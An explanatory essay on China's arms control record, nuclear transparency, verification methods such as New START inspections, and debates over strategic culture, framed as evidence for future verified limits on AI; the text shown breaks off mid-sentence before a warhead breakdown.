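# China's record on transparency and arms control, and what it implies for verified limits on AI

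## Background: arms control, verification and what is meant by strategic culture

Arms control is any agreement or pledge between rivals that limits weapons or their use. Verification is checking, by inspection or monitoring, that the parties keep to an agreed limit. China has signed or ratified more than 20 multilateral arms control treaties, it lets international inspectors into its chemical plants, and it has long promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. But it has kept the number and location of those weapons secret.

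China's record on transparency and arms control matters for AI because the most capable models come mainly from the United States and China, so a limit on them would do little good unless both countries kept to it. Any government considering such a limit needs some idea of what China would promise and how much of the promise it would let others check. Weapons treaties are an imperfect guide, but they provide most of the evidence.

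### Declared limits and verified ones

China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as no-first-use. No inspector could confirm this promise, because a missile meant only for retaliation can look just like one meant for a first strike, and only a war would test it conclusively. A declared limit is a promise of restraint with no agreed means of checking it. Such a limit can still affect behaviour. Li and Zhao (2016), in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, judged that no-first-use does guide how China develops and operates its nuclear weapons, though a rival has to take this on trust.

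Inspectors can verify a cap on numbers by counting. The standard example is New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that ran from February 2011 to February 2026 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the checks worked. Each side gave the other a list of how many warheads were on each missile. Inspectors could then arrive at a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. They had 18 visits a year, ten of them to bases with deployed weapons. They couldn't look at everything, but they didn't need to, because a side that put extra warheads on a missile could not know which missile the inspectors would choose.

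Visits like these, to a declared or suspected place, are called on-site inspections. They can answer questions that are hard to answer from a distance, such as how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. They also worry the host, because an inspector who comes to count warheads might learn how they work. New START dealt with this by letting the host cover the warheads, as long as inspectors could still count them. Rules like this, which let the host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors get an answer to the agreed question, are called managed access.

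States also check agreements with their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which are called national technical means. A state can use these without the other state's consent, though a treaty can make them more effective. For example, Russia had to give the United States 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left the factory at Votkinsk, which made the missile easier for American satellites to follow.

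Verification shapes what a treaty limits. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20. The United States and Russia normally keep their bomber weapons in storage, so inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count, and the negotiators settled on an arbitrary number.

A verified limit can also become a declared one while the number stays the same. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data, and the United States responded in kind. American officials then had to rely on national technical means. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department could say only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for one more year without verification. The treaty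 expired before the United States gave a formal answer.

### Openness about intentions and about capabilities

Transparency of intentions is openness about policy, such as when a state would use a weapon, while transparency of capabilities is openness about the number, location and performance of the weapons it has. China is fairly open about its nuclear policy but closed about its nuclear forces, and it defends this approach. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's latest policy paper on the subject, states that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance." It calls the no-first-use pledge the most practical transparency measure and holds that each country should decide for itself what else to disclose.

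That document gives no information about the size of China's nuclear force, where it is deployed, or how China decides how much is enough, according to *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* (Mokry, 2026). Its closest thing to a reason for the omission is a demand that nuclear transparency take full account of each country's security environment and interests.

China's rivals mostly want to know what military forces it has. A government can change its policy quickly, whereas missiles take years to build, so a cautious planner in Washington will give more weight to the missiles. That seems reasonable, although nobody can infer what the weapons are for from their number alone.

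Some steps are useful even though they fall short of either kind of openness. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, reduces misunderstanding without limiting forces. In September 2024, for instance, China notified the countries concerned before launching an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

### From outsider to treaty member

The People's Republic dates its active part in multilateral arms control from 1971, when it gained its seat at the United Nations. It was an original party to the Chemical Weapons Convention and, in September 1996, one of the first states to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. It joined the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020 and ratified a protocol on firearms trafficking in 2023. Its official list of arms control agreements now has 26 entries, from the Antarctic Treaty to a ban on blinding lasers, although some are protocols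 or amendments to others. *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control* (Meier and Staack, 2022) describes a country that has given up its earlier restraint and now actively shapes the global security order. But the length of the list is a poor measure of how much verification China accepts, since it includes agreements like the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

China has explained its position on arms control in three white papers, published in 1995, 2005 and November 2025. These are official policy statements written mainly for foreign readers. *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* (Mokry, 2025) compares them. The 1995 paper was cautiously optimistic about the world after the Cold War and emphasised China's own troop cuts and low defence spending. The 2005 paper added sections on missiles and on an arms race in space, and presented China as a constructive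 supporter of existing treaties. The 2025 paper is much more pessimistic. In it, China blames "a certain country", plainly the United States, for wrecking the arms control system. It also has a new chapter on outer space, cyberspace and military AI, where China wants to help write the rules.

China's nuclear commitments hardly changed in those thirty years. All three papers include a no-first-use pledge, a commitment to keep the nuclear force at the minimum that security requires, and a promise never to station nuclear weapons abroad. The papers are good evidence of what China wants other governments to believe about it and what it is willing to promise publicly, but weak evidence of what it does.

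### The dispute over strategic culture

The 2025 white paper traces China's arms control policy partly to a "cultural tradition of harmony". Scholars have argued for decades about whether any such tradition exists and whether it affects what China does. They call the general idea strategic culture. *Strategic Culture and China* (Scobell 2005) defines it as the lasting assumptions that a country's political and military elites hold about the role of war in human affairs and how well force works. *Caveat Emptor* (Johnston 2023) describes it through assumptions about how frequent conflict is, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how effective violence is. A culture is hyper-militarist if its members rate all three very high, and hyper-pacifist if they rate all three very low. Any set of these assumptions leads to a ranking of strategies that feels like common sense to the people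 who hold them.

China's official view is that its tradition favours defence and restraint. Supporters of this view cite Confucian teaching, in which a virtuous ruler attracts followers without having to conquer them. They also cite Sunzi (Sun Tzu), the reputed author of the *Art of War*, who ranked subduing the enemy without fighting above winning a hundred battles. Many people in China seem to believe this view sincerely. Mahnken's *Secrecy and Stratagem* describes Chinese strategists who contrast a bellicose Western way of war with their own pacifist tradition. Ford's *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (2016) discusses a scholarly version by Huiyun Feng, who accepts that China calculates power like other states but argues that Confucian ethics make its realism defensive.

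The best-known challenge came from the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston in *Cultural Realism* (Johnston, 2020; first published in 1995). To test the idea, he first searched ancient Chinese military texts for a consistent ranking of strategies. His methods included cognitive mapping, which traces a text's claims about cause and effect. He then looked for the same ranking in the preferences of Ming dynasty (1368–1644) officials and in what the dynasty did about the Mongols on its border.

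Johnston found two sets of ideas, a Confucian one that was mostly idealised talk and another that officials acted on. He called the second "parabellum", after the Latin saying "if you want peace, prepare for war". It was a hard realism that preferred to attack but took close account of who was stronger at the time. He also concluded that strategic cultures may differ less between countries than proponents of the concept suppose.

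Scobell agrees that there are two strands but thinks both operate. He argues that Chinese leaders sincerely believe in their peaceful tradition, and that this belief lets them see almost any use of force as defensive. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, also rejects the pacific reading and finds in the classics a preference for a sudden, overwhelming first blow followed by withdrawal.

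Stevens makes a smaller point that matters more for transparency, which is that five of the seven classics stress operational security. One calls for "secrecy, silence, and great internal strength". This is weak evidence for why China hides its warhead numbers today. Armies everywhere conceal their plans before a battle, and Stevens concedes that nobody can properly trace the texts' influence on the leadership while Xi Jinping's China is so closed.

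Culture may not explain China's behavior at all, and may just be a flattering name for the interests of a weak state. In *Harmony and War*, Wang (2010) studied the Song and Ming dynasties across six centuries and found that rulers stayed on the defensive when they were weak and pursued territory and total victory when they were strong. Antimilitarist Confucianism was dominant throughout, so it can hardly explain the difference. Wang similarly argues that China adopted its policy of "peaceful development" mainly because it was weaker than the United States.

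Wang and Johnston both expect China to use more force as it grows stronger, so it would be hard to tell from China's behavior which explanation is right. Johnston attributes the pattern to a learned way of thinking, while Wang attributes it to what states do in that position. Johnston is wary of careless uses of culture. He insists on testing it against other explanations, finds several strategic cultures inside China at once (one of them liberal and internationalist), and would rather drop the phrase "Chinese strategic culture" altogether. Without such care, the argument tends to become circular, as Scobell mocked: "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act."

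Weakness may not explain everything either. Li and Zhao attribute the differences between Chinese and American nuclear thinking only partly to unequal strength. They attribute the rest to nuclear philosophies that each country developed over years of practice, such as China's preference for restricting the use of nuclear weapons before abolishing them. These philosophies are a kind of culture, but one that is decades old and owes little to the Ming dynasty.

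### Three explanations and what each implies

China publishes its nuclear policy and hides its forces, yet it lets inspectors into its chemical industry. The three main possible explanations are inherited culture, relative weakness, and the secrecy of a one-party state. They can all be partly true. The most useful difference between them is in what each predicts will happen as China grows stronger.

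If inherited culture explains why China promised restraint and hid its forces when it was poor, China should keep doing both as it grows richer and stronger, and should behave the same way with AI as with missiles. This prediction assumes the official version of Chinese strategic culture, plus a traditional preference for secrecy. Johnston's parabellum version implies instead that China's restraint will fade as the balance of power shifts in its favor.

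If China is secretive because it is relatively weak, it should need secrecy less as it catches up. A state whose forces could clearly survive an attack loses less when a rival learns how many there are, and may even gain by showing them. But Wang reads China's restraint as a product of weakness too, so a more open China might also be less restrained. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* makes a similar point about the 2025 paper, that more transparency would not necessarily have been a good sign because giving up secrecy could mean a move away from a defensive posture.

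One explanation for China's secrecy is one-party rule. Ford argues that the Chinese Communist Party cannot point to elections to justify its rule, so it claims superior virtue and competence. It therefore works hard to control what people at home and abroad think about China, and has what he calls an "inflexible fear of admitting error". Ford was writing about foreign policy in general, so applying his argument to arms control is an inference. It is a natural one, because an inspector is an outsider with the standing to announce that the party has broken its word. If this explanation is right, growing stronger would not make China more open; only a change in how the party governs would. The party would also be secretive about civilian matters of no military value, and would accept inspections most readily where it could control what the inspectors see and who hears about it.

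Strategic culture and one-party rule are both possible explanations for China's secrecy, and both predict that China will stay closed even when it is strong. Waiting to see whether it opens up will therefore not show which explanation is right. Comparing its secrecy across different fields might, because a general cultural habit should appear in all of them, while a party protecting itself would be more selective about what it keeps secret.

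China's capabilities grew enormously between 1995 and 2025, but Mokry found that its principles had barely changed and that it still did not disclose its nuclear numbers. This counts only slightly against relative weakness as an explanation, because China still regards itself as the weaker nuclear power. On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China's nuclear strength was "by no means at the same level" as that of the United States or Russia, and that China would therefore stay out of disarmament negotiations for the time being.

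## The argument that transparency favours the stronger side

Chinese officials and scholars defend their country's secrecy by pointing to its weakness. Their argument, the weaker-side argument, is that openness about capabilities helps a strong state deter attack but makes a weak one more vulnerable. If a state with thousands of warheads publishes the number, its rivals will be more cautious, but if a state with a few dozen does so, an attacker learns how few it would have to destroy.

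### The argument in Chinese writing

A 2012 article in Beijing Review, a state-run magazine for foreign readers, set out the argument briefly and clearly. Its author, a research fellow at the China Institute of International Studies, the foreign ministry's think tank, argued that a strong country gains "an effect of strategic deterrence" by displaying its forces, while a weak one becomes "even more vulnerable" once others can see how little it has. The author thought it wrong to hold both to the same standard, and expected weak countries to be suspicious when powerful ones asked them to open up.

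The author also appealed to tradition. Sun Tzu taught that all warfare depends on deception, and Deng Xiaoping advised China to keep a low profile. In the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the statesman Zhuge Liang defeats a much stronger enemy by making it believe that an empty fortress is full of ambushes. For the author, the story shows how a weak country can protect itself by being opaque. These cultural examples don't add much, since the military reasoning would apply to a weak state anywhere. The author took the fortress story from a book by two American political scientists.

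According to the article, it also matters little how many nuclear weapons China has or where they are, because China has promised not to use them first. This is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, since publishing the numbers should do no harm if they matter so little. The two claims are consistent only if the numbers are unimportant to countries that China might threaten but very important to a country that might attack China.

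The government makes the case more diplomatically. In a 1991 working paper for the United Nations, China said that openness should not come at the expense of any state's security, a principle it later called "undiminished security for all". In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a senior member of China's legislature, added that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first. China was still repeating much the same principles in 2015, according to a chapter of *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* by Wu Riqiang, a nuclear specialist at Renmin University in Beijing. Wu also reports that, in private dialogues, Chinese scholars tell Americans that the United States could publish its exact number of warheads without weakening its deterrent, because it has so many, but that China could not.

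Li (2015), in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, describes the traditional Chinese view that a small nuclear force needs greater secrecy. He also describes a fear of "technical lagging", the belief that falling behind in technology invites attack, which dates back to the First Opium War. If that belief is right, a disclosure that reveals no target can still be dangerous, because it may show that China is behind.

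### How secrecy protects a small force

A nuclear force deters a nuclear attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate with a second strike. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013) lists four ways to guarantee a second strike. A state can build many weapons, keep at least one very quiet submarine at sea at all times, launch its silo missiles on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads and noisy submarines, and in peacetime it stored most of its warheads away from its missiles.

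China relied instead on "first strike uncertainty", which Wu defines as the probability that a country that attacks first will still suffer nuclear retaliation. To be deterred, the attacker only has to doubt that it can destroy every warhead, because even a few that survive could do terrible damage. Wu describes uncertainty as an enemy for the United States but "an ally" for China, which can manage with fewer weapons because of it.

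Hiding can work well. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, but there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. Wu warns against reading too much into this, because American intelligence puts far more effort into tracking China's nuclear weapons than it put into tracking Iraq's missiles.

A simple example shows how much secrecy can be worth. Suppose a state hides 20 missiles among 200 sites, each equally likely to hold one. An attacker has 100 warheads, each with a 0.8 chance of destroying its target. If the attacker does not know which sites hold missiles, its best option is to send one warhead to each of 100 sites. Each missile then has a 0.5 chance of being at a targeted site, and so a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 chance of being destroyed. On average, 20 × (1 − 0.4) = 12 missiles survive.

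If the attacker knows which 20 sites hold missiles, it can send five warheads to each. A missile then survives only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.2^5, or 0.00032. The average number of survivors is 20 × 0.00032, or about 0.006, so almost certainly no missiles survive, compared with a dozen if their locations are secret.

Partial knowledge also helps the attacker. If inspectors visited 100 of the sites and found them all empty, and the missiles then stayed where they were, the attacker could send one warhead to each of the other 100. About 20 × 0.2 = 4 missiles would survive, so the state would have lost most of its protection even though inspectors never saw a missile.

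Publishing only the total does less damage. The attacker still does not know where to aim, so 12 missiles survive on average, but it learns how much missile defence it would need to stop them. An attacker that knows the total is 20 can plan to intercept about a dozen missiles, whereas one that knows only that the total is between 20 and 60 might have to stop 36. Knowing the total also lets an attacker stop searching once it has found 20 missiles, because it can be sure it has missed none.

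This mattered a great deal to China around 2000, when it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, all in silos and slow to fuel. Zhang wrote around then, in *Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, that China's deterrent depended on "quantitative ambiguity", meaning doubt about how many weapons it had. Zhang predicted that once China had mobile missiles and missile submarines, it would depend mainly on doubt about where they were and would worry less about revealing the total.

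The weaker-side argument is therefore a strong reason not to disclose locations, or technical details that would help an attacker find or intercept missiles. It is a weaker reason not to disclose the total number of weapons, and no reason to hide policy. Wu makes a similar distinction in his chapter. He would keep secret the exact number of weapons, where China stores and deploys them, their precise range and accuracy, and how their guidance works. But he thinks a rough total would do no harm, and that naming new missiles and announcing their test flights would help, because rivals would learn that China can retaliate. He recommended that China publish an upper limit of 300 or 500 warheads.

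### Why inspections are hard to agree

States can have reasons other than weakness to fear inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when agreement would save both sides money. A state can remove its rival's fear of secret cheating by allowing inspections, but Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle is what else those inspections would reveal.

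In their model, one state may build new weapons, and another monitors it and can respond by attacking or by arming itself. Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating a bad bet. If we ignore a discount for delay, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that monitors catch the work if it has not yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the deal. G is the gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the work. With made-up values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, monitors must catch unfinished work at least 62.5% of the time.

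Monitoring also has an upper limit. Inspectors might learn so much about a state's defences that their own government would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it had learned, than keep the deal. A state that foresees this will refuse inspections. A deal that depends on inspections is therefore possible only if deterring cheating takes no more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow. The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

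Weapons that are small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods need closer monitoring than others. Inspections are also more dangerous for a state that keeps other secrets near the weapons. A closed political system adds to the danger, because inspectors may come across corruption or dissent as well as military secrets. In the missile example, checking 100 empty sites would cut the number of survivors from 12 to 4, with half the sites still to visit.

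Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and thorough inspections could have shown this. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents plot against him, and the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with that office or his palaces. Senior American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of what it is hiding.

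Strong states have refused inspectors too. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because inspections would have shown how low its stocks were. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles. It later decided it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and other secrets. In 1987 the two sides agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

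This makes China's fear of inspectors look fairly ordinary, and suggests that growing stronger would not remove it. Better verification methods might remove it. Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral third party as the inspector, although a rival's spies can exploit one, as they did in Iraq. They also suggest improving satellites and sensors until inspectors are unnecessary. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, agrees that it is hard to prove compliance without helping spies, but thinks the political conditions for a deal have to come first.

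### What secrecy costs

Secrecy keeps a small force safe only if it makes rivals cautious, and it may instead lead them to build more weapons. Wu himself points out that American planners want forces that can cope with every uncertainty, so uncertainty raises the number of weapons they think they need. Uncertainty about how many missiles China has might therefore deter an American attack but also encourage the United States to build more missile defences, which China would then have to overcome.

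Some outside estimates of China's arsenal have been implausibly high. Phillip Karber, a professor at Georgetown University, and Viktor Yesin, a Russian general, both argued that China had thousands of warheads. Wu responded in 2013 with a calculation based on outside estimates of how much nuclear material China had produced. At 4 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium per warhead, 1.8 tonnes of plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and 16 tonnes of uranium for 640. If China held half its material in reserve, it would have roughly 200 to 300 warheads.

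This is a convincing reply, but Wu had to rely on foreign estimates because China doesn't publish its warhead total. He also acknowledges that China's secrecy has led some foreign scholars to oppose further cuts in their own countries' arsenals. An official total might have helped, though people who suspected China of hiding thousands of warheads might not have believed it.

It is also unclear how well uncertainty deters. China tested its first bomb in 1964, yet the Soviet Union still made nuclear threats against it in 1969. In an earlier version of his paper, Wu took this as proof that a little uncertainty is not enough, and found that the superpowers began to credit China with some ability to retaliate only after it deployed a better missile, the DF-3, in the 1970s. Wu's later study, *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled a Soviet first strike in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and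 found China's retaliation "far from assured" in every case. He concluded that China needs very little certainty to feel that it can deter an attack. But perhaps neither superpower wanted to attack China in those years, in which case its secrecy was not really tested.

A more serious objection is that secrecy protects a state that is growing stronger just as well as a weak one. The *Beijing Review* author assured readers in 2012 that China would not spend heavily on enlarging its nuclear arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has since estimated that the arsenal grew from 500 warheads in January 2024 to about 600 a year later, according to The Diplomat's *China's Growing Nuclear Buildup and the Global Nuclear Outlook* (2025). If China had adopted even the higher of Wu's proposed limits, it would have had to stop at 500 or openly break its word, but because it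 had published no limit, it did not have to explain the increase.

China's record also doesn't fit the argument neatly. In the 1980s and 1990s, when China was much weaker than it is now, it let American scientists visit almost all of its nuclear weapons laboratories and its test sites. According to Wu, China knew that some of the visitors were intelligence officers. The visits ended after a US congressional report in 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs. Wu concludes that China's openness depended on how far the two countries trusted each other. This suggests that weakness makes a state secretive mainly towards countries that it thinks might attack it.

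Some Chinese secrecy has no obvious military purpose. When Wu was writing, China still kept the address of its missile force's headquarters off every map, although it had received several senior American officials there. It let the Russian public aboard one of its destroyers in 2007, three years before it let the Chinese public do the same. Wu blames habit and a closed political culture, and says China is secretive about its military partly because its government is secretive in general. This supports the view that one-party rule explains part of China's secrecy, since a state has no need to hide a ship from its own citizens after showing it to foreigners.

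Britain and France also have small arsenals, but they are more open about them than China is. Pacific Forum (2019) notes that Britain has disclosed a total of 225 warheads and France has said it has no more than 300. Wu argues that they can be more open because each always has a quiet missile submarine on patrol, so its deterrent would survive even if everyone knew the total. But China is not alone in its secrecy. According to SIPRI, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared the size of their stockpiles.

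### Should a stronger China show more?

If openness helps the strong, China should want more of it as it grows stronger. Kardon (2010), in *China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency*, found that some Chinese writers were starting to draw this conclusion. In July 2010 the newspaper *Global Times* ran an editorial headlined "Transparent drills add edge to deterrence". Others favoured openness for domestic reasons. Major General Luo Yuan spoke of the people's "right to know" how the government spends money on the military, and thought that knowing about its achievements would make them more patriotic.

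Wu's chapter describes a range of views among Chinese specialists. Yang Chengjun saw excessive secrecy as a sign of low confidence and wanted more visits, hotlines and joint exercises. Fan Jishe wanted a white paper on why China keeps its nuclear force small and why other countries should believe its promises. Li Bin expected openness to grow anyway. Like Zhang, he thought the total would matter less once the missiles were harder to find, and he also thought trade, the internet and commercial satellites would make secrets harder to keep.

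Chen Zhou doubted that more openness would help China, because Western countries would go on accusing it whatever it disclosed. Guo Rui found some evidence for this view. Western news organisations gave China more credit for openness when their countries had good relations with China, but not when it had disclosed more.

China has shown many of its weapons at parades. Its nuclear missiles first appeared in public at one in 1984, and it showed new missiles in 1999, 2009 and 2015. Television commentators mentioned only the type of each weapon in 1984 and 1999, but they named the missiles in 2009 and 2015. The 2009 parade included 52 new weapons systems, and the defence ministry called it an important step towards transparency. But a parade does not show how many missiles a country has, where it keeps them or how well they work. Li Daguang of China's National Defense University said that "parades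 are not actual war", and Kardon calls this kind of openness pageantry.

China's publicity about its submarines was similarly selective. In October 2013 state media suddenly ran long reports on the country's nuclear submarine fleet, which was more than 40 years old. Yang Wang examined the reports in *Evaluating China's New Military Transparency and Openness*, a paper for the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office. The photographs seemed to show a first-generation missile submarine, although a newer type was already in service. One English-language report presented the publicity as a step towards transparency and stressed how far Chinese submarines lagged behind those of other powers. A Chinese-language report emphasised that the submarines' missiles could destroy cities on the American west coast. Yang Wang writes that China's neighbours wondered, "if the intention is peaceful, why show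 off the weapons?"

These displays fit the weaker-side argument quite well because they advertise China's ability to retaliate without helping anyone find its missiles. Kardon expected China to become more open as its forces improved, and it later showed more of its weapons but did not say how many it had.

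## Nuclear weapons: a pledge on use and secrecy about numbers

China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. It still pledges not to do so "at any time and under any circumstances", but it has never published how many weapons it has.

### The pledge and the treaty China proposed

In 1964 China announced that its bomb was for self-defence and for resisting American nuclear blackmail. *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* (Niu 2025) traces the accusation of blackmail to the Korean War. President Truman said in November 1950 that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons against Chinese troops, and in May 1953 the Eisenhower administration threatened to use them. Mao Zedong did not trust the Soviet Union to protect China, and in January 1955 the government decided to build its own nuclear industry.

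China's leaders thought a few weapons would be enough. Premier Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large". A year later, according to Zhang (2026) in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Mao told the Soviet ambassador that four hydrogen bombs could destroy a country like West Germany. A force that only has to hit a few cities in retaliation can be small and doesn't have to be fast. China therefore gave up little by making the pledge in 1964, when it had no hope of winning a nuclear exchange with either superpower.

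China also promises never to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none. India is the only other nuclear-armed state with a no-first-use policy, and it attaches conditions, as CSIS's *How is China Modernizing its Nuclear Forces?* notes.

The Soviet Union had also pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but Russia dropped the pledge in 1993. In January 1994 China sent a draft treaty on mutual no-first-use to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other four nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Niu reads the timing as a sign that Russia's reversal worried China, although China did not criticise it in public. Later that year China and Russia promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other, but the United States made no such promise.

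A mutual pledge would require a bigger concession from the United States than from China. The United States promises to defend allies such as Japan, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and would have to give up part of that promise. China has no allies under its nuclear protection. This difference helps explain why China keeps proposing the pledge and the United States keeps declining, though it doesn't make the proposal insincere.

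China and the United States agreed in June 1998 not to aim their nuclear weapons at each other. All five powers made a similar joint statement in May 2000 and repeated it in January 2022, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). De-targeting is even harder to check than no-first-use, because no satellite can see what is in a missile's guidance computer and a crew can quickly enter new coordinates. In July 2024 China again proposed mutual no-first-use, in a working paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that called for either a treaty or a joint political statement. The joint statements are all declared limits, as is the pledge that China and the United States made later that year to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

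### Can anyone check the pledge?

Analysts cannot inspect China's intentions, so they look for signs that its forces could not easily strike first. The strongest sign is that China stores most of its warheads away from its missiles. Before a launch, crews would have to move the warheads to the missiles and fit them, which takes time and which satellites might detect. A government planning a surprise attack would not keep its weapons this way. The practice is also risky for China, because an enemy might strike before the crews had finished, so it is better evidence of China's intentions than a statement that carries no risk.

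Storing warheads apart from missiles is still limited evidence. It shows only that China is not ready to strike first at the moment, since crews can fit the warheads during a crisis. Foreigners also have to infer the practice from intelligence because they cannot visit the storage sites. Inspectors could in principle confirm it by checking randomly chosen missiles, as they did under New START, but China would then have to reveal where its missiles are.

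China's newer weapons weaken this sign. Since 2020, China has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. A crew can hide a mobile missile while fitting its warhead, but a silo cannot move, and foreign analysts had found all three fields by 2021. The surest way to save a missile in a known silo is to launch it before the enemy's warheads land. Americans call this "launch on warning", and the Chinese term is "early warning counterstrike". It requires missiles with their warheads already fitted, satellites and radars that can detect an attack, and leaders who can decide within minutes.

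*Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) concludes that China is probably adopting a launch-on-warning posture. China has large warning radars at five or more sites and three satellites that foreign analysts believe can detect missile launches, though China describes them as telecommunications satellites. In 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that China was making its new silos part of a launch-on-warning system. Some Chinese experts disagreed at an unofficial dialogue in Shanghai in March 2024, arguing that only a country with a very small arsenal needs to launch on warning, so China needs it less as its arsenal grows. But China's equipment suggests that it is adopting the posture, as does its 2025 white paper, which lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it is improving.

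Launching on warning is consistent with no-first-use as long as the warning is right. If China launches on a false warning, it will have used nuclear weapons first by mistake. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thinks its leaders would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate. Once the warheads are on the missiles, China also can no longer point to separate storage as evidence that it is unready to strike first.

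So far the change is small. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that China may have had up to 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026, compared with about 24 two years earlier. They think nearly all the rest were in storage. The Pentagon believes that China has put missiles in more than 100 of the new silos, but nobody has confirmed that any of these missiles carry warheads.

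Cheng looked for five signs that China was moving away from its pledge and found two: more warheads fitted to missiles and a higher state of alert. The other three were missing. China has not dropped the pledge from its recent policy papers, and Chinese writers who want to abandon it remain a minority. Its missile forces do not seem to practise striking first. Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has found that their launch exercises are set after an enemy has used nuclear weapons and include simulated radioactive contamination. The two signs Cheng found would also appear if China only wanted to retaliate faster.

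### What experts think the pledge is worth

American officials have been dismissive of China's no-first-use pledge. Admiral Charles Richard, then commander of US nuclear forces, said in 2021 that he could drive a truck through it. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, suggested that China's growing missile force gave it a first-strike capability in practice. Kristensen replied that one could say the same of any nuclear-armed state.

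The sceptics' best documentary evidence is a 2004 Chinese military text, *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*. It lists situations in which China might lower its nuclear threshold, including conventional attacks on its nuclear plants or major cities and threats to the regime's survival. The text recommends nuclear threats in such cases but also reaffirms no-first-use. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the passage may be a bluff meant to deter conventional attacks.

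Chinese experts also disagree about the no-first-use pledge. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general who supports the pledge, reports that its critics think it has not made China safer and would leave the country passive in a war over Taiwan. Its supporters answer that Russia gave up its own pledge in 1993 and NATO expanded anyway. Song Minghang, a master's student in Shanghai, worked through a Chinese first strike on the United States and found that missile defences would stop all but a few of the missiles. Song therefore recommended keeping the pledge, but doubted that any country would honour one if its existence were at stake. Song's practical argument for the pledge depends on China's arsenal being weak, so it becomes less convincing as China adds missiles.

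Niu makes the strongest case for taking the pledge seriously, arguing that China has never made a nuclear threat in any of its disputes and that its long campaign for no-first-use has made breaking its word more embarrassing. That seems right for peacetime, and for crises in which China has other options. But embarrassment would matter much less to leaders who were losing a war over Taiwan and feared for their own survival, and nothing in the record shows what they would do.

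### How outsiders count the weapons

The best-known public estimates of China's arsenal come from the Pentagon, which uses classified intelligence, and from a small team led by Kristensen, which uses public information, including the Pentagon's reports. The team publishes its figures in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, most recently in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Two of its members also write SIPRI's estimates, so agreement between SIPRI and the *Bulletin* is not independent confirmation.

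SIPRI estimated that China had 410 warheads in January 2023 and about 620 in January 2026, with only about 20 of those added in the last year. The Pentagon's estimate rose from about 200 in 2020 to 600 in 2024, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Zhang estimates that China had about 290 in 2019. The arsenal has therefore roughly doubled since around 2020 if Zhang's starting figure is right, or tripled if the Pentagon's is.

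Kristensen's team works out roughly how many launchers China has, assigns a number of warheads to each type, and considers how much nuclear material China has probably produced. The breakdown in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) makes the assumptions visible:

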